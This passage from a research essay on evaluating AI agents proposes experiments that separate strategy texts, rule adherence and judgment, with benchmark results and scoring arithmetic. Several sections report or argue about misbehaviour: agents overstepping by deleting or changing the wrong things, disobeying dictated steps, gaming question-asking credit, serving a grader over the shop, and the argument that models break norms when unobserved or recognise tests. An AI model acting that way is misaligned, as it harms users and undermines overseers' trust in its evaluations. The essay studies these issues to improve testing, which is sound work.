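One of the published examples suggests that the 4.7% may reflect the wording of the tasks rather than a near-total lack of judgment. The task is to schedule a customer meeting. The complete version bans access to protected profiles, and its description of the profile tool warns that the tool exposes private account information and isn't needed. The version without restrictions drops both the ban and the warning, and also invites the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opened the profile was doing what the text suggested. The guidelines for writing these versions allow such invitations, so other tasks may have the same flaw. A fair test would delete the rule and keep the rest of the text neutral.

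### How models fill gaps

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks, which were explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, in varying combinations, so the researchers could compare how often models met the same requirement when it was stated and when it wasn't.

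Models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when it was left out. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This happened more often for requirements about format (70.7%) than for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather (22.9%). Gaps in a company's policy usually involve conditional requirements, because the policy's writers didn't foresee the situation.

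The models' guesses were also unstable. Success on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much between prompts as success on stated ones. When a vendor updated its model, success fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly double the rate for stated ones. A model may therefore seem to have good judgment under one prompt and lose it when the wording or model version changes, so a test should leave the same requirement unstated in several different prompts.

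Stating every requirement in the prompt isn't a complete solution. Models met a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but when a prompt contained 19 requirements, GPT-4o met only 85.0% of them.

These were single replies from older models, but agents show a similar weakness. *EComAgentBench* (2026) tested seven models on 662 shopping tasks. Their average accuracy was 51.8% when the request left at most one requirement implicit and 27.2% when it left three or more. Adding explicit requirements had no such effect, so the difficulty came from the implicit requirements rather than the total number of requirements.

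Model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave, have gaps too. Researchers at Anthropic, Thinking Machines Lab and elsewhere generated over 300,000 requests in which two values conflict (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*). In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting that promises a 50% saving from cloud computing, with no caveats. Twelve models answered, and a classifier scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

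To find out whether flaws in the text were responsible, the researchers looked at five OpenAI models that share one published specification. All five answers had compliance problems on 1.1% of randomly sampled requests, and on 5.1% of requests where the models strongly disagreed. If very different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together. For example, under the specification, models are supposed to assume good intentions but also to restrict risky information.

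On other requests, the models gave different answers that all complied with the specification. Every model refused to explain how to build a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer means of self-defence. The specification didn't settle which response was better.

Disagreement between models is an easy way to find likely gaps in the instructions, but it doesn't prove that a gap exists. Models can disagree about a clear rule if some of them are bad at following it. The method also misses any gap that all the models fill in the same way.

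### Asking before acting

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice gaps in their instructions and ask about them. It removes, blurs or contradicts three to five necessary facts in each of 300 software and database tasks. The agent can get each fact only by asking a simulated colleague about it. Most of the gaps become visible only during the work. In the database tasks, the share of gaps Claude Opus 4.6 asked about fell from 61% to 11% when it had only the task description to go on.

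In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks and 69.1% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the facts. When it had to ask for missing facts, it solved 39.3% and 9.4%. Newer models score much higher on the benchmark's leaderboard, where Claude Fable 5.2 has 77.3 and Opus 4.6 has 38.3. The scores are unlabeled, but their margins of error are consistent with pass rates.

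The benchmark's system prompt instructs the agent to ask whenever it can't resolve something itself. Whether the agent asks therefore depends partly on how well it follows instructions, and partly on its judgment about which gaps it can't resolve alone.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents that were free to act. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 server and software maintenance tasks, varying how clearly the request stated the action, the target and the likely reach of any damage. Among runs in which the agent acted, 55.8% to 67.8% affected the wrong object or went further than necessary, depending on the model and scaffold. Vagueness about the target worsened results the most. When the request named the target exactly, 67.9% of runs in which the agent acted were safe and successful, compared with 8.6% when the request was at its vaguest.

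The scaffold also affected whether the agent asked. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in the Codex scaffold but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both scaffolds (38.3% and 44.5%), so the tendency to ask also depends partly on the model. Evaluators comparing models' judgment should at least give them all the same way to ask.

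Agents often ask about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, only 24% of 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated.

### What makes an answer right?

Without a rule, evaluators need some other standard, and reasonable standards can disagree. The table imagines how the gift case might turn out.

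| Standard | Best answer to the gift case |
|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Refund the buyer's card, as seven of ten experienced clerks would |
| The writer's later ruling | Give store credit, which the shop's owner says she would have wanted |
| Consequences | Pay the customer, because in this run the buyer didn't mind |
| Credit for asking | Check with a supervisor |

Agreement with experts is a good test when the experts mostly agree with each other. Yang and colleagues used a weak form of it, keeping any requirement that at least one of three annotators considered important. But experts reward the customary answer and can mark down a better one that they hadn't thought of. They may also disagree. In the study of model specifications, three models judged whether answers complied, and their agreement on Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.42. One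 judge accepted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution because it contained nothing false, while another objected to the omission. Evaluators could drop contested cases, but the remaining ones would be those where custom is strongest and judgment matters least. They could instead give each answer credit in proportion to the share of experts who chose it.

The writer's later ruling has the advantage of coming from the person whose wishes the agent is supposed to serve. But it rewards lucky guesses about private preferences, and the writer may be influenced by how things turned out. Huang and colleagues in effect use this standard, since they judge every version by the restrictions in the complete one, including restrictions the agent never saw. *π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of personal assistants, calls a hidden wish recoverable if the agent could infer it from earlier sessions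 or files, or learn it by asking. Recoverability is a useful condition for fairness, so an agent shouldn't lose marks over store credit unless the shop's records or staff could have revealed the owner's preference. The owner should also give her ruling before she sees any model's answer.

Consequences are easier to check objectively. Ji and colleagues compare the state of the system before and after each run. But outcomes reward luck. Suppose a request to delete "the old branch" of a code repository could refer to any of four branches. Deleting the right one is worth 1 point, deleting a wrong one costs 5, and asking first costs 0.1. A guess is worth

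$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times (-5) = -3.5$$

on average, while asking and then deleting the right branch is worth 0.9. Yet a grader that looks only at the outcome gives a lucky guess 1 point, more than it gives the agent that asked. It would be fairer to score the choice by its average result over everything that might have been true, given what the agent knew. With these numbers, guessing is better than asking only if the agent is more than about 98% sure.

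DeepSeek-V4 in OpenCode had the highest rate of safe success in the study, 36.8% of all runs, but also the highest rate of overstepping, 46.3%. It could therefore rank first or last, depending on how heavily the scoring penalizes harm such as a wrong deletion.

Giving an agent credit for asking questions rewards it for admitting that it doesn't know something, which outcome scores often fail to do. An agent could exploit this by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues use the same $F_1$ score that the ComtradeBench audit used for trade records. Here precision is the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about.

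An agent that uncovers four of five gaps with 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. However, every task in the benchmark contains at least three gaps that only a person can fill. An agent could therefore learn to always ask something, and it would then ask needless questions in a shop where most refunds are routine. Adding tasks with no gaps, or with gaps that a competent clerk would settle alone, would test for this.

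The score also depends on who answers the agent's questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task, and agents that got such an answer scored 0.14 on average, against 0.29 for the rest. Timing matters too, since asking where to send a refund is little use after it has been sent. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that the main benchmarks of long agent tasks don't vary the point at which clarification happens.

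Asking questions can't help an agent that doesn't notice something is missing. Agents can easily tell when they have no goal, but nothing in their instructions reveals that a restriction has been left out. Huang and colleagues estimated how much success would rise if every agent that asked a question then did as well as it had with complete instructions. The gain was 24.1 points when the goal was missing but only 3.2 points when the restrictions were missing.

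The right standard depends on the gap. For a reversible choice such as store credit, a ruling the writer makes in advance is probably enough, provided the agent could have worked out her preference. Where a mistake would be expensive or permanent, the expected consequences should count for more. In both cases, the agent should be allowed to ask, but asking should carry a penalty rather than earn points automatically.

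### Convention, or a guess at the grader's wishes?

A model might score high on such tests only because it has learned what people usually do. The high success rate on unstated format requirements fits this explanation, and Yang and colleagues suggest that training has built such habits into the models. Convention is also a large part of human judgment, and a clerk who knows how other shops handle gifts is useful. Relying on convention becomes a problem when the usual answer is wrong for a particular shop or customer.

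Evaluations can test for more than convention by using rules that no model could have learned beforehand. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put a model into a simulated community, such as a café, with an arbitrary hidden rule about which door to use or what shape the queue should take. The researchers wrote 50 such rules. The model had 200 steps to work out the rule by watching other agents, some of which broke it and got a public red mark. It then had to complete new tasks in which the shortest route always broke the rule. The best language model completed its task without breaking the rule in 55.3% of episodes.

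A convention learned in training would be little help here, so the result is good evidence that the best model can infer local expectations. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes changed their behaviour after their own violations but learned little from other agents' behaviour or penalties. But the community does have a rule, so this tests whether a model can discover a hidden rule, not how well it chooses when there is none.

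Another test changes one fact that should affect the decision and keeps everything else the same. The shop could run the gift case once where the buyer is the customer's mother and once where the buyer is a former partner who has asked the shop not to contact him. An agent that handles both cases the same way is probably following a habit. Ji and colleagues made a similar comparison by varying whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the risk was low and 64.0% when it was high. This is evidence against careful judgment in those models, though the researchers changed only the wording of the request, and the models were fairly weak by late-2026 standards.

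Guessing the grader's wishes is harder to rule out, because good judgment also involves working out what someone wants. The two differ in whose wishes the agent serves. Evaluators could run the gift case twice, once with a note that a reviewer rewards quick decisions and once with a note that the reviewer rewards caution, while keeping the shop's interests the same. If the agent's choice changes with the note, it is serving the reviewer rather than the shop.

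Training can produce the same problem. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a real gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each useless one. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. They conclude that the model learned a general skill in detecting uncertainty. That may be right, but both sets of tasks use the same simulated colleague and always contain several gaps, so the model could also have learned what this benchmark rewards. A test with a different colleague, and with some tasks that need no questions, would help distinguish these explanations.

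*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues more generally that, because training rewards behaviour only in episodes that someone scores, a model may learn to weigh the penalty for breaking a norm against the gain, and break the norm whenever the gain is large enough. No record from training would then show how the model behaves after deployment. Taken strictly, the argument also limits what any judgment test can prove if developers use its results in further training. Keeping some test cases out of training would reduce the problem, although a model might still recognise that it is being tested.

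## What experiment would separate strategy, adherence and judgment?

The experiment would run several models in several scaffolds, with strategy texts by several authors. Each task would come in matched versions that differ only in how much of the decision the text settles. Separate studies have tried most parts of this design, but no published study appears to have combined them all.

### Three versions of each task

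Each task needs at least one decision that a grader can check from the records. In the refund shop, the decision could be where to send the money when the headphones were a gift.

| Version | What the text contains about gifts | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Dictated | "Refund 80 dollars to the card ending in 4417" | Carry out the action |
| Stated | "Refunds for gifts go to the card that paid" | Apply the rule, then carry out the action |
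| Omitted | Nothing, but the shop's records show how it handled earlier gifts | Choose well, then carry out the action |

Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of cases when told the exact action, 81% when given only the rule and 54% when given neither. If it carries out actions equally well in all three conditions, it applied the rule correctly in 81/90 = 90% of cases and chose well without it in 54/90 = 60%. Comparing the raw 54% with another model's score would mix differences in judgment with differences in how well the models carry out actions.

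The versions of a task must differ only in the factor being tested. *AM-Bench*'s version without restrictions removed a rule but also invited the agent to do what that rule had banned. *EA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work with imperfect instructions, avoids hand-editing by generating paired versions from a single record of the task's facts and requirements.

The omitted rule also has to be something a sensible agent could work out. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents arbitrary rules, such as which letter case to use in a notification. Without the rule, no tested model succeeded more than about 8% of the time, and the few successes were lucky guesses. Omitting an arbitrary rule is a good way to show that a task depends on it, but it doesn't measure judgment.

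As with the company handbooks, the stated version should run under two rules, such as refunding the original card and giving store credit, to catch models that act out of habit. Liu and colleagues wrote three rules for every task. GPT-6 Astra completed 49%, 49% and 76% of computer tasks under the individual rules, but only 38% under all three. Some of that drop is inevitable because the model has to pass each task three times instead of once.

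The division by 90% assumes that knowing the exact action doesn't make the rest of the task easier. One way to check this is to ask the agent about the rule directly. Liu and colleagues gave a multiple-choice question to a separate copy of the agent just before it acted, so the question couldn't influence the run. On computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra answered 97% of these questions correctly but completed only 58% of the runs. Most of its failures therefore didn't come from misunderstanding the rule, though an agent that can recall a rule when asked may still forget it forty steps later.

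### Rules enforced by code

A fourth version keeps the stated rule and adds code that blocks any action that would break it. For example, if the refund tool rejects every card except the one used for the purchase, the agent can't break the gift rule. The score then measures how well the strategy works when the agent always follows it. A low score suggests that the text is poor or the task is hard. If the score is high with the code but low with the rule merely stated, the text is good but the models aren't following it.

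*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) comes closest to testing all four versions. Its agent manages a simulated project over 44 turns while the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and mentions finished ones again. The agent should carry out each step only once unless the user orders a repeat. One version of the agent's instructions omits this rule, and another states it. In a third version, a program that tracks the project also gives the agent an instruction each turn, for example that a step is already done. In the last, the program refuses to record any step that would break the rules. The table shows how often Qwen3-235B completed a ten-step project without a mistake.

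| Qwen3-235B | Rule omitted | Rule stated | Action directed | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 27% | 38% | 84% | 98% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 29% | 80% | 88% | 95% |

Reasoning more than doubled the success rate when the rule was present but made almost no difference when it was missing. A benchmark with only one of these versions would have been misleading about how reasoning affects this model.

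The runs in the first column used a different schedule of requests, so they aren't perfectly comparable with the others. Zhang and colleagues removed that difference in a smaller test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stating the rule raised its successes from 16 to 32 out of 32 with reasoning, and from 4 to 11 without. The agents that failed without the rule didn't necessarily show poor judgment, because they treated a new request for a finished step as a new order, which some users would want.

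The 84% shows that dictating an action doesn't guarantee that the model will take it. In a related set of runs, 32 of the model's 36 errors were steps it took even though the program had told it not to. Evaluators therefore need to check the logs from the dictated version of a task, so that they don't count disobedience as poor execution.

Scores with the rule enforced reveal little about the models. A much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, also reached 98%, and a trivial program that agreed to every request would have scored 99%. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found the same effect in ComtradeBench's production scaffold, where the code made the decisions and the models tied. Evaluators should use the enforced version to compare texts, and run a trivial program through it to see how much of the score comes from the code alone.

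Only some rules are suitable for automatic enforcement. Zhang and colleagues turned the airline policy of τ²-bench into a gate that checks the agent's tool calls, which raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. The smaller model rarely broke the policy, and the gate didn't change its score. *NOMOS* (2026), which also turns written policies into such checks, reports a rise from 39.2% to 47.6% on the airline tasks and no significant change on the retail ones. On another benchmark, the agent had to recognise from free text when to act. There, a gate that relied on a language model to interpret the text blocked many correct actions and lowered the small model's score from 63% to 55%. Evaluators should enforce only rules that code can check from the records, and test the gate on cases with known answers.

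### Crossing models, scaffolds and authors

Every model should run in every scaffold with every text, because otherwise their effects can be confused. In *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variance in ability across all runs on SWE-bench Verified's public leaderboard, but most of those runs used a model and a scaffold that appeared in no other run. Where models and scaffolds were crossed, on that leaderboard and another, the model accounted for 81% to 91% of the variance, the scaffold for 5% to 14% and the particular pairing for 4% to 5%.

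Several authors should write the strategy texts, each with the same instructions, the same amount of time, the same list of cases to cover and no access to any model's results. Without a shared list, a more thorough author will write rules for cases that others leave to the model's judgment, and adherence to those rules will look like better judgment. The evaluators then make the omitted version by deleting the author's rule for one case. They also test an empty text and a filler text of the same length as the strategy text.

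*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to comparing skill authors. For 23 tasks, it tested the benchmark's own skill against the five marketplace skills that looked most relevant, in three combinations of model and scaffold. A lower-ranked skill did better than the top-ranked one in 23% of the comparisons. In a separate test with three models and three scaffolds, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others on 37% of 87 tasks. Chance would produce some of these cases, but the results are a good reason not to rely on one skill author or one agent system.

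The text must also reach the model in the same way in every scaffold. Many scaffolds show only a skill's name and description, so the model must decide whether to open the file. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that several mid-range open models in Claude Code opened the right skill on only about a third of tasks. Once they opened it, they followed it about as well as models with twice their overall score. When a model hasn't opened the file, its failure to follow the skill looks like poor adherence. Putting the text in the prompt avoids this problem, and evaluators who want to study how agents find skills can vary the delivery separately.

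*ClawShiftBench* (Zhao, Chen and Yang, 2026) shows how much the skill and the scaffold can affect scores. When the skill's text was in the prompt of a single model call, seven models averaged 41.3% with no skill, 41.8% with a wrong one and 98.8% with the right one. In a second experiment, the models averaged 93.6% with the skills in the prompt, but 63.3%, 52.2% and 32.8% with the same skills and tasks in three full scaffolds. Between 6 and 8 of the 21 pairs of models also changed order. The tests with no skill and with a wrong one ran only in the prompt setting, so the lower scores in the scaffolds could mean that the agents never opened the skill, misapplied it or failed at something else.

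Tools need to be controlled as carefully as texts. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) assigns a fixed set of tools to each task and switches off any tool that only one scaffold offers. Otherwise, a scaffold with richer tools would seem to benefit less from skills because it needed them less. The planned experiment is the largest crossed design of this kind, with 11 models, 4 scaffolds, 3 ways of providing skills and 2 memory settings. It covers only four tasks, and repeating each combination three times would bring the total to 3,168 runs. No results have been published yet.

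| Study | Models and scaffolds | What varied in the strategy | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 7 models; a plain prompt and 3 scaffolds | No rule, wrong rule, right rule (plain prompt only) | Several authors; rule removed or enforced in the full scaffolds |
| Dong and colleagues | 11 models, 4 scaffolds | No skill, chosen skill, library of skills | Results; several authors; enforced rules |
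| Cheng and colleagues | 3 models, 3 scaffolds | With and without skills; rival skills in three combinations | Matched stated and omitted cases; enforced rules |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 models, mostly one setup | Rule omitted, stated, directed, enforced | Several authors; crossed scaffolds |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 models, 1 scaffold | Eight versions of a repair plan | Several authors; several scaffolds; enforced plans |

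### The statistical model

The analysis can extend the logistic model that Hardy and colleagues fit to leaderboards. Let $p$ be the probability that model $m$, in scaffold $h$ with strategy text $s$, succeeds at version $v$ of task $i$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_v + M_{mv} + S_{sv} + H_{hv} + (MS)_{msv} + (MH)_{mhv} + (SH)_{shv} + (MSH)_{mshv} + T_{iv} + \dots$$

The dots stand for terms that pair the tasks with models, texts and scaffolds. The subscript $v$ marks which of the four versions is used: dictated, stated, omitted or enforced. Every effect has this subscript because a model may be good at following rules but bad at choosing without them.

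| Term | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| $\beta_v$ | Average success in version $v$ |
| $M_{m,\text{dictated}}$ | The model's skill at carrying out a known action |
| $M_{m,\text{stated}} - M_{m,\text{dictated}}$ | How well the model applies rules, beyond what its execution predicts |
| $M_{m,\text{omitted}} - M_{m,\text{dictated}}$ | How good the model's judgment is, beyond what its execution predicts |
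| $S_{s,\text{enforced}}$ | What the text is worth when the agent cannot break it |
| $S_{s,\text{stated}} - S_{s,\text{enforced}}$ | How easy the text is to follow |
| $S_{s,\text{omitted}}$ | Whether the text helps in cases it doesn't cover, perhaps by explaining its purpose |
| $(MS)_{ms,\text{stated}}$ | How well the text suits the model |
| $H_{hv}$ and $(MH)_{mhv}$ | The scaffold's general help, and its fit with the model |
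| $(SH)_{shv}$ | Whether some texts work better in some scaffolds |
| $(MSH)_{mshv}$ | Any fit specific to one combination of all three |
| $T_{iv}$ | How easy the task is |

All of these are relative to the other models, texts or scaffolds in the study. Terms that let the scaffold's effect differ between versions are worth adding, because in *Safety Under Scaffolding* the interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about three times as large as the scaffold's main effect.

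Tasks can be random effects, but with only three or four models, scaffolds and authors, it is safer to treat those as fixed.

### An invented example

This example uses one scaffold and two models to keep the arithmetic simple. Strategy 1 is better than strategy 2, and both cover the same cases.

| | Stated cases | Unstated cases | Score if 90% are stated | Score if 50% are stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
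| Model X, strategy 1 | 90 | 50 | 86 | 70 |
| Model X, strategy 2 | 70 | 50 | 68 | 60 |
| Model Y, strategy 1 | 80 | 70 | 79 | 75 |
| Model Y, strategy 2 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

X is better at following the good strategy, while Y has better judgment. If 90% of the cases are stated, X with strategy 1 scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86. X outscores Y 86 to 79 with strategy 1, but Y outscores X 70 to 68 with strategy 2.

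These four scores average 75.75. The models' averages are 1.25 points above and below that, the strategies' averages are 6.75 points above and below, and each score is 2.25 points away from the overall average plus its model and strategy effects. Squaring these differences gives 1.6 for the model, 45.6 for the strategy and 5.1 for the interaction, so the strategy explains 87% of the variance among the four scores, the model 3% and the interaction 10%.

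If only half of the cases are stated, Y leads under both strategies, and the shares become 47% for the strategy, 47% for the model and 5% for the interaction. The models and texts are unchanged.

| Stated cases | Strategy | Model | Interaction | Leader with strategy 1 | Leader with strategy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 9% | 9% | X by 10 | Tie |
| 90% | 87% | 3% | 10% | X by 7 | Y by 2 |
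| 80% | 90% | 0% | 10% | X by 4 | Y by 4 |
| 50% | 47% | 47% | 5% | Y by 5 | Y by 10 |
| 20% | 4% | 96% | 0.4% | Y by 14 | Y by 16 |

At 80%, the model's share is zero because the strengths of X and Y cancel out, even though they differ by 4 points under either strategy and by 20 points in judgment. Shares therefore depend on the mix of tasks. The people who build a benchmark set that mix, usually without meaning to, when they decide how many cases their policy covers. A company with a different mix can use the benchmark's scores for stated and unstated cases, but not its shares.

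The share of variance each factor explains also depends on which outcome the study measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) asked models to think of unusual uses for objects. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were but only 4% of the variance in how many there were.

Suppose that, in the example, enforcing strategy 1 brings both models to 92 on stated cases, and enforcing strategy 2 leaves both at 70. Strategy 2's low scores then come from its text, since the models lose no points to imperfect adherence. Under strategy 1, X loses 2 points to imperfect adherence and Y loses 12. If enforcing strategy 1 doesn't affect the unstated cases, Y would lead X by 89.8 to 87.8 when 90% of cases are stated. A team that can put the rules into code should prefer Y, although X scores higher on the ordinary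 benchmark.

### Crediting the interaction

The 10% interaction in the example arises because X uses the good strategy better than Y does. Like an interaction between model and scaffold, it is due to both factors, and there are several ways to report it.

| Treatment | Model | Strategy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported separately | 3% | 87% | 10% |
| All credited to the model | 13% | 87% | |
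| All credited to the strategy | 3% | 97% | |
| Split by Shapley values | 8% | 92% | |

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, assign each factor its average contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. If the model is added first, it explains 3%. If the strategy is added first, the strategy explains 87%, leaving 13% for the model. The model's Shapley value is the average of 3% and 13%, which is 8%. With two factors, this method always splits the interaction equally between them.

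The method is consistent and treats the factors alike, but its answer depends on how the analyst defines them. It splits a three-way interaction between model, scaffold and text equally, so each gets a third. If the analyst combines the scaffold and text into one factor, the model gets half of the same interaction, and no experiment could show that either share is correct.

The same method can split a gain in score into parts that the total doesn't show. For example, in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, Bek, Bok and Sun (2026) gave agents financial tasks with written procedures, executable tools, both or neither.

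| | No tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 36.6 | 56.1 |
| Documents | 42.2 | 52.8 |

Documents and tools together add 16.2 points. Documents add 5.6 points to an agent without tools but subtract 3.3 from one that has them, so their Shapley value, the average of the two effects, is about 1.2. Tools add 19.5 points without documents and 10.6 with them, for a Shapley value of about 15.1. Adding documents is worthwhile if the agent has no tools but apparently not if it already has them, so the 1.2 average doesn't describe either choice a company would face.

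Even the −3.3 may not be due to the documents alone. Bek and colleagues limited each run to 12 turns, and reading documents used some of those turns. The agents with both resources also had to call the tools less directly than the agents with only tools did.

Splitting the interaction equally between two factors is most misleading when either factor is enough alone. In *ClawsBench* (2026), skills alone raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate by 47 points and a separate "meta" prompt alone raised it by 54, but the interaction was −51, so together they added about 50 points, roughly what each added alone. The Shapley values would be 21.5 points for skills and 28.5 for the prompt, which wrongly suggests that removing either one would lower the success rate by more than 20 points.

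The statistical model involves similar choices. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* states that a decomposition of this kind depends on assumptions about which factors interact and how finely to group the tasks. It reports the model that predicted best out of eight fitted with different assumptions. Reporting the interaction separately, alongside the cell scores, lets readers apply whichever convention suits their question.

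### How many runs?

The number of runs depends mostly on the smallest interaction worth finding. In the example, X leads Y by 10 points on stated cases with strategy 1 and by 0 with strategy 2, a difference of 10 points. Finding a true difference of that size 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, requires a standard error of about 10 / 2.8 = 3.6 points. If every run were independent, that would take

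$$n = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.0357^2} \approx 525$$

runs in each of the four cells, or 2,100 in total. Finding a plain 10-point difference between two models at 80% and 70% would take about 290 runs in each of two cells, so the interaction costs nearly four times as much.

A reasonable full design has four models, three scaffolds, four texts and 60 tasks, with three attempts at each. The stated, omitted and enforced versions each need 4 × 3 × 4 × 60 × 3 = 8,640 runs. The dictated version needs 2,160, because the order determines the action and a single neutral text is enough. The total is 28,080 runs, compared with 21,120 in Liu and colleagues' study of repair plans. Shi and colleagues paid about $0.40 per task for Kimi K2.6 in Terminus-2 and $3.60 for Claude Opus 4.8. At those rates, this design would cost between $11,000 and $100,000.

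This gives 540 runs for each model and text in the stated version. Runs of the same task aren't independent. Differences in difficulty cancel when all the cells share the same tasks, and if those differences make up half of the variance, the error from chance is about 2.5 points. But the advantage of one pairing over another also varies from task to task. If its standard deviation is 20 points, using 60 tasks adds an error of 2.6 points, however often the agents repeat them. The combined error is about 3.6 points, which is just small enough. The share of variance and the standard deviation are guesses, and a pilot study should replace them.

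| Design | Runs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 28,080 | |
| No enforced version | 19,440 | Telling a poor text from poor adherence |
| One scaffold | 9,360 | Evidence that the results hold in any other scaffold |
| One attempt per task | 9,360 | Telling a combination that always fails from bad luck |
| One text | 8,640 | Telling a strong model from one that suits this author |
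| Two models, two texts, one scaffold | 2,520 | All of the wider comparisons, and interactions smaller than about 14 points |

Dropping the dictated version would save only 8% of the runs and make every other version harder to interpret. It would be better to use more tasks with fewer repeats. With 180 tasks and one attempt at each, the same number of runs would detect an interaction of about 8 points instead of 10, though someone would have to write the extra tasks. Repeating a quarter of the tasks would still give an estimate of how much results vary by chance.

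Even the full design is too small to answer some questions. Within a single scaffold, it can detect an interaction between model and text only of about 14 points or more, and a three-way interaction would have to be larger still. Four authors are also too few to show how much authors differ in general. By the rough calculation used earlier for scaffolds, the true variance between authors could be from 0.3 to 14 times the estimate. With ten authors, it could be from 0.5 to 3.3 times the estimate.

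### What to publish

*HEPTABench* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for testing agents on particle physics. Evaluators specify six things separately: the task, its supporting material, the model, the company that hosts the model, the scaffold, and any extra tools or skills. The software saves the exact settings, the agent's actions and output files, and the evidence behind each grade, so anyone can regrade a run later without repeating it.

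When Bek and colleagues audited the graders in their financial study, they found that one had required risk labels to match exactly. The skill documents contained the accepted labels, so agents with the documents had an unfair advantage. After the researchers corrected the grader and regraded the stored runs, the gain from skills on that task fell from 37.6 points to 7.9.

For the combined experiment, evaluators should publish:

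- the number of attempts and successes for every combination of model, scaffold, text and task version, with unfinished runs counted separately
- the full strategy texts, the instructions and time the authors had, and any model they used while writing
- all versions of each task, the standard for the right answer in omitted cases, and the evidence from which an agent could have inferred it
- a list of which decisions each scaffold makes, with software versions, hosting company and limits on time, turns and tokens
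- the enforcement code, and the score of a trivial program running behind it
- the graders, and their results on empty and fabricated answers
- adherence measured from the logs, separately from success
- the share of stated cases, and the results for other shares
- the statistical model, the treatment of interactions, and whether the evaluators chose both before seeing the results

The omitted cases are the only part that evaluators should not publish in full immediately, because later models may learn the answers in training. Evaluators can release half the cases with the results and keep the rest for the next round of models.
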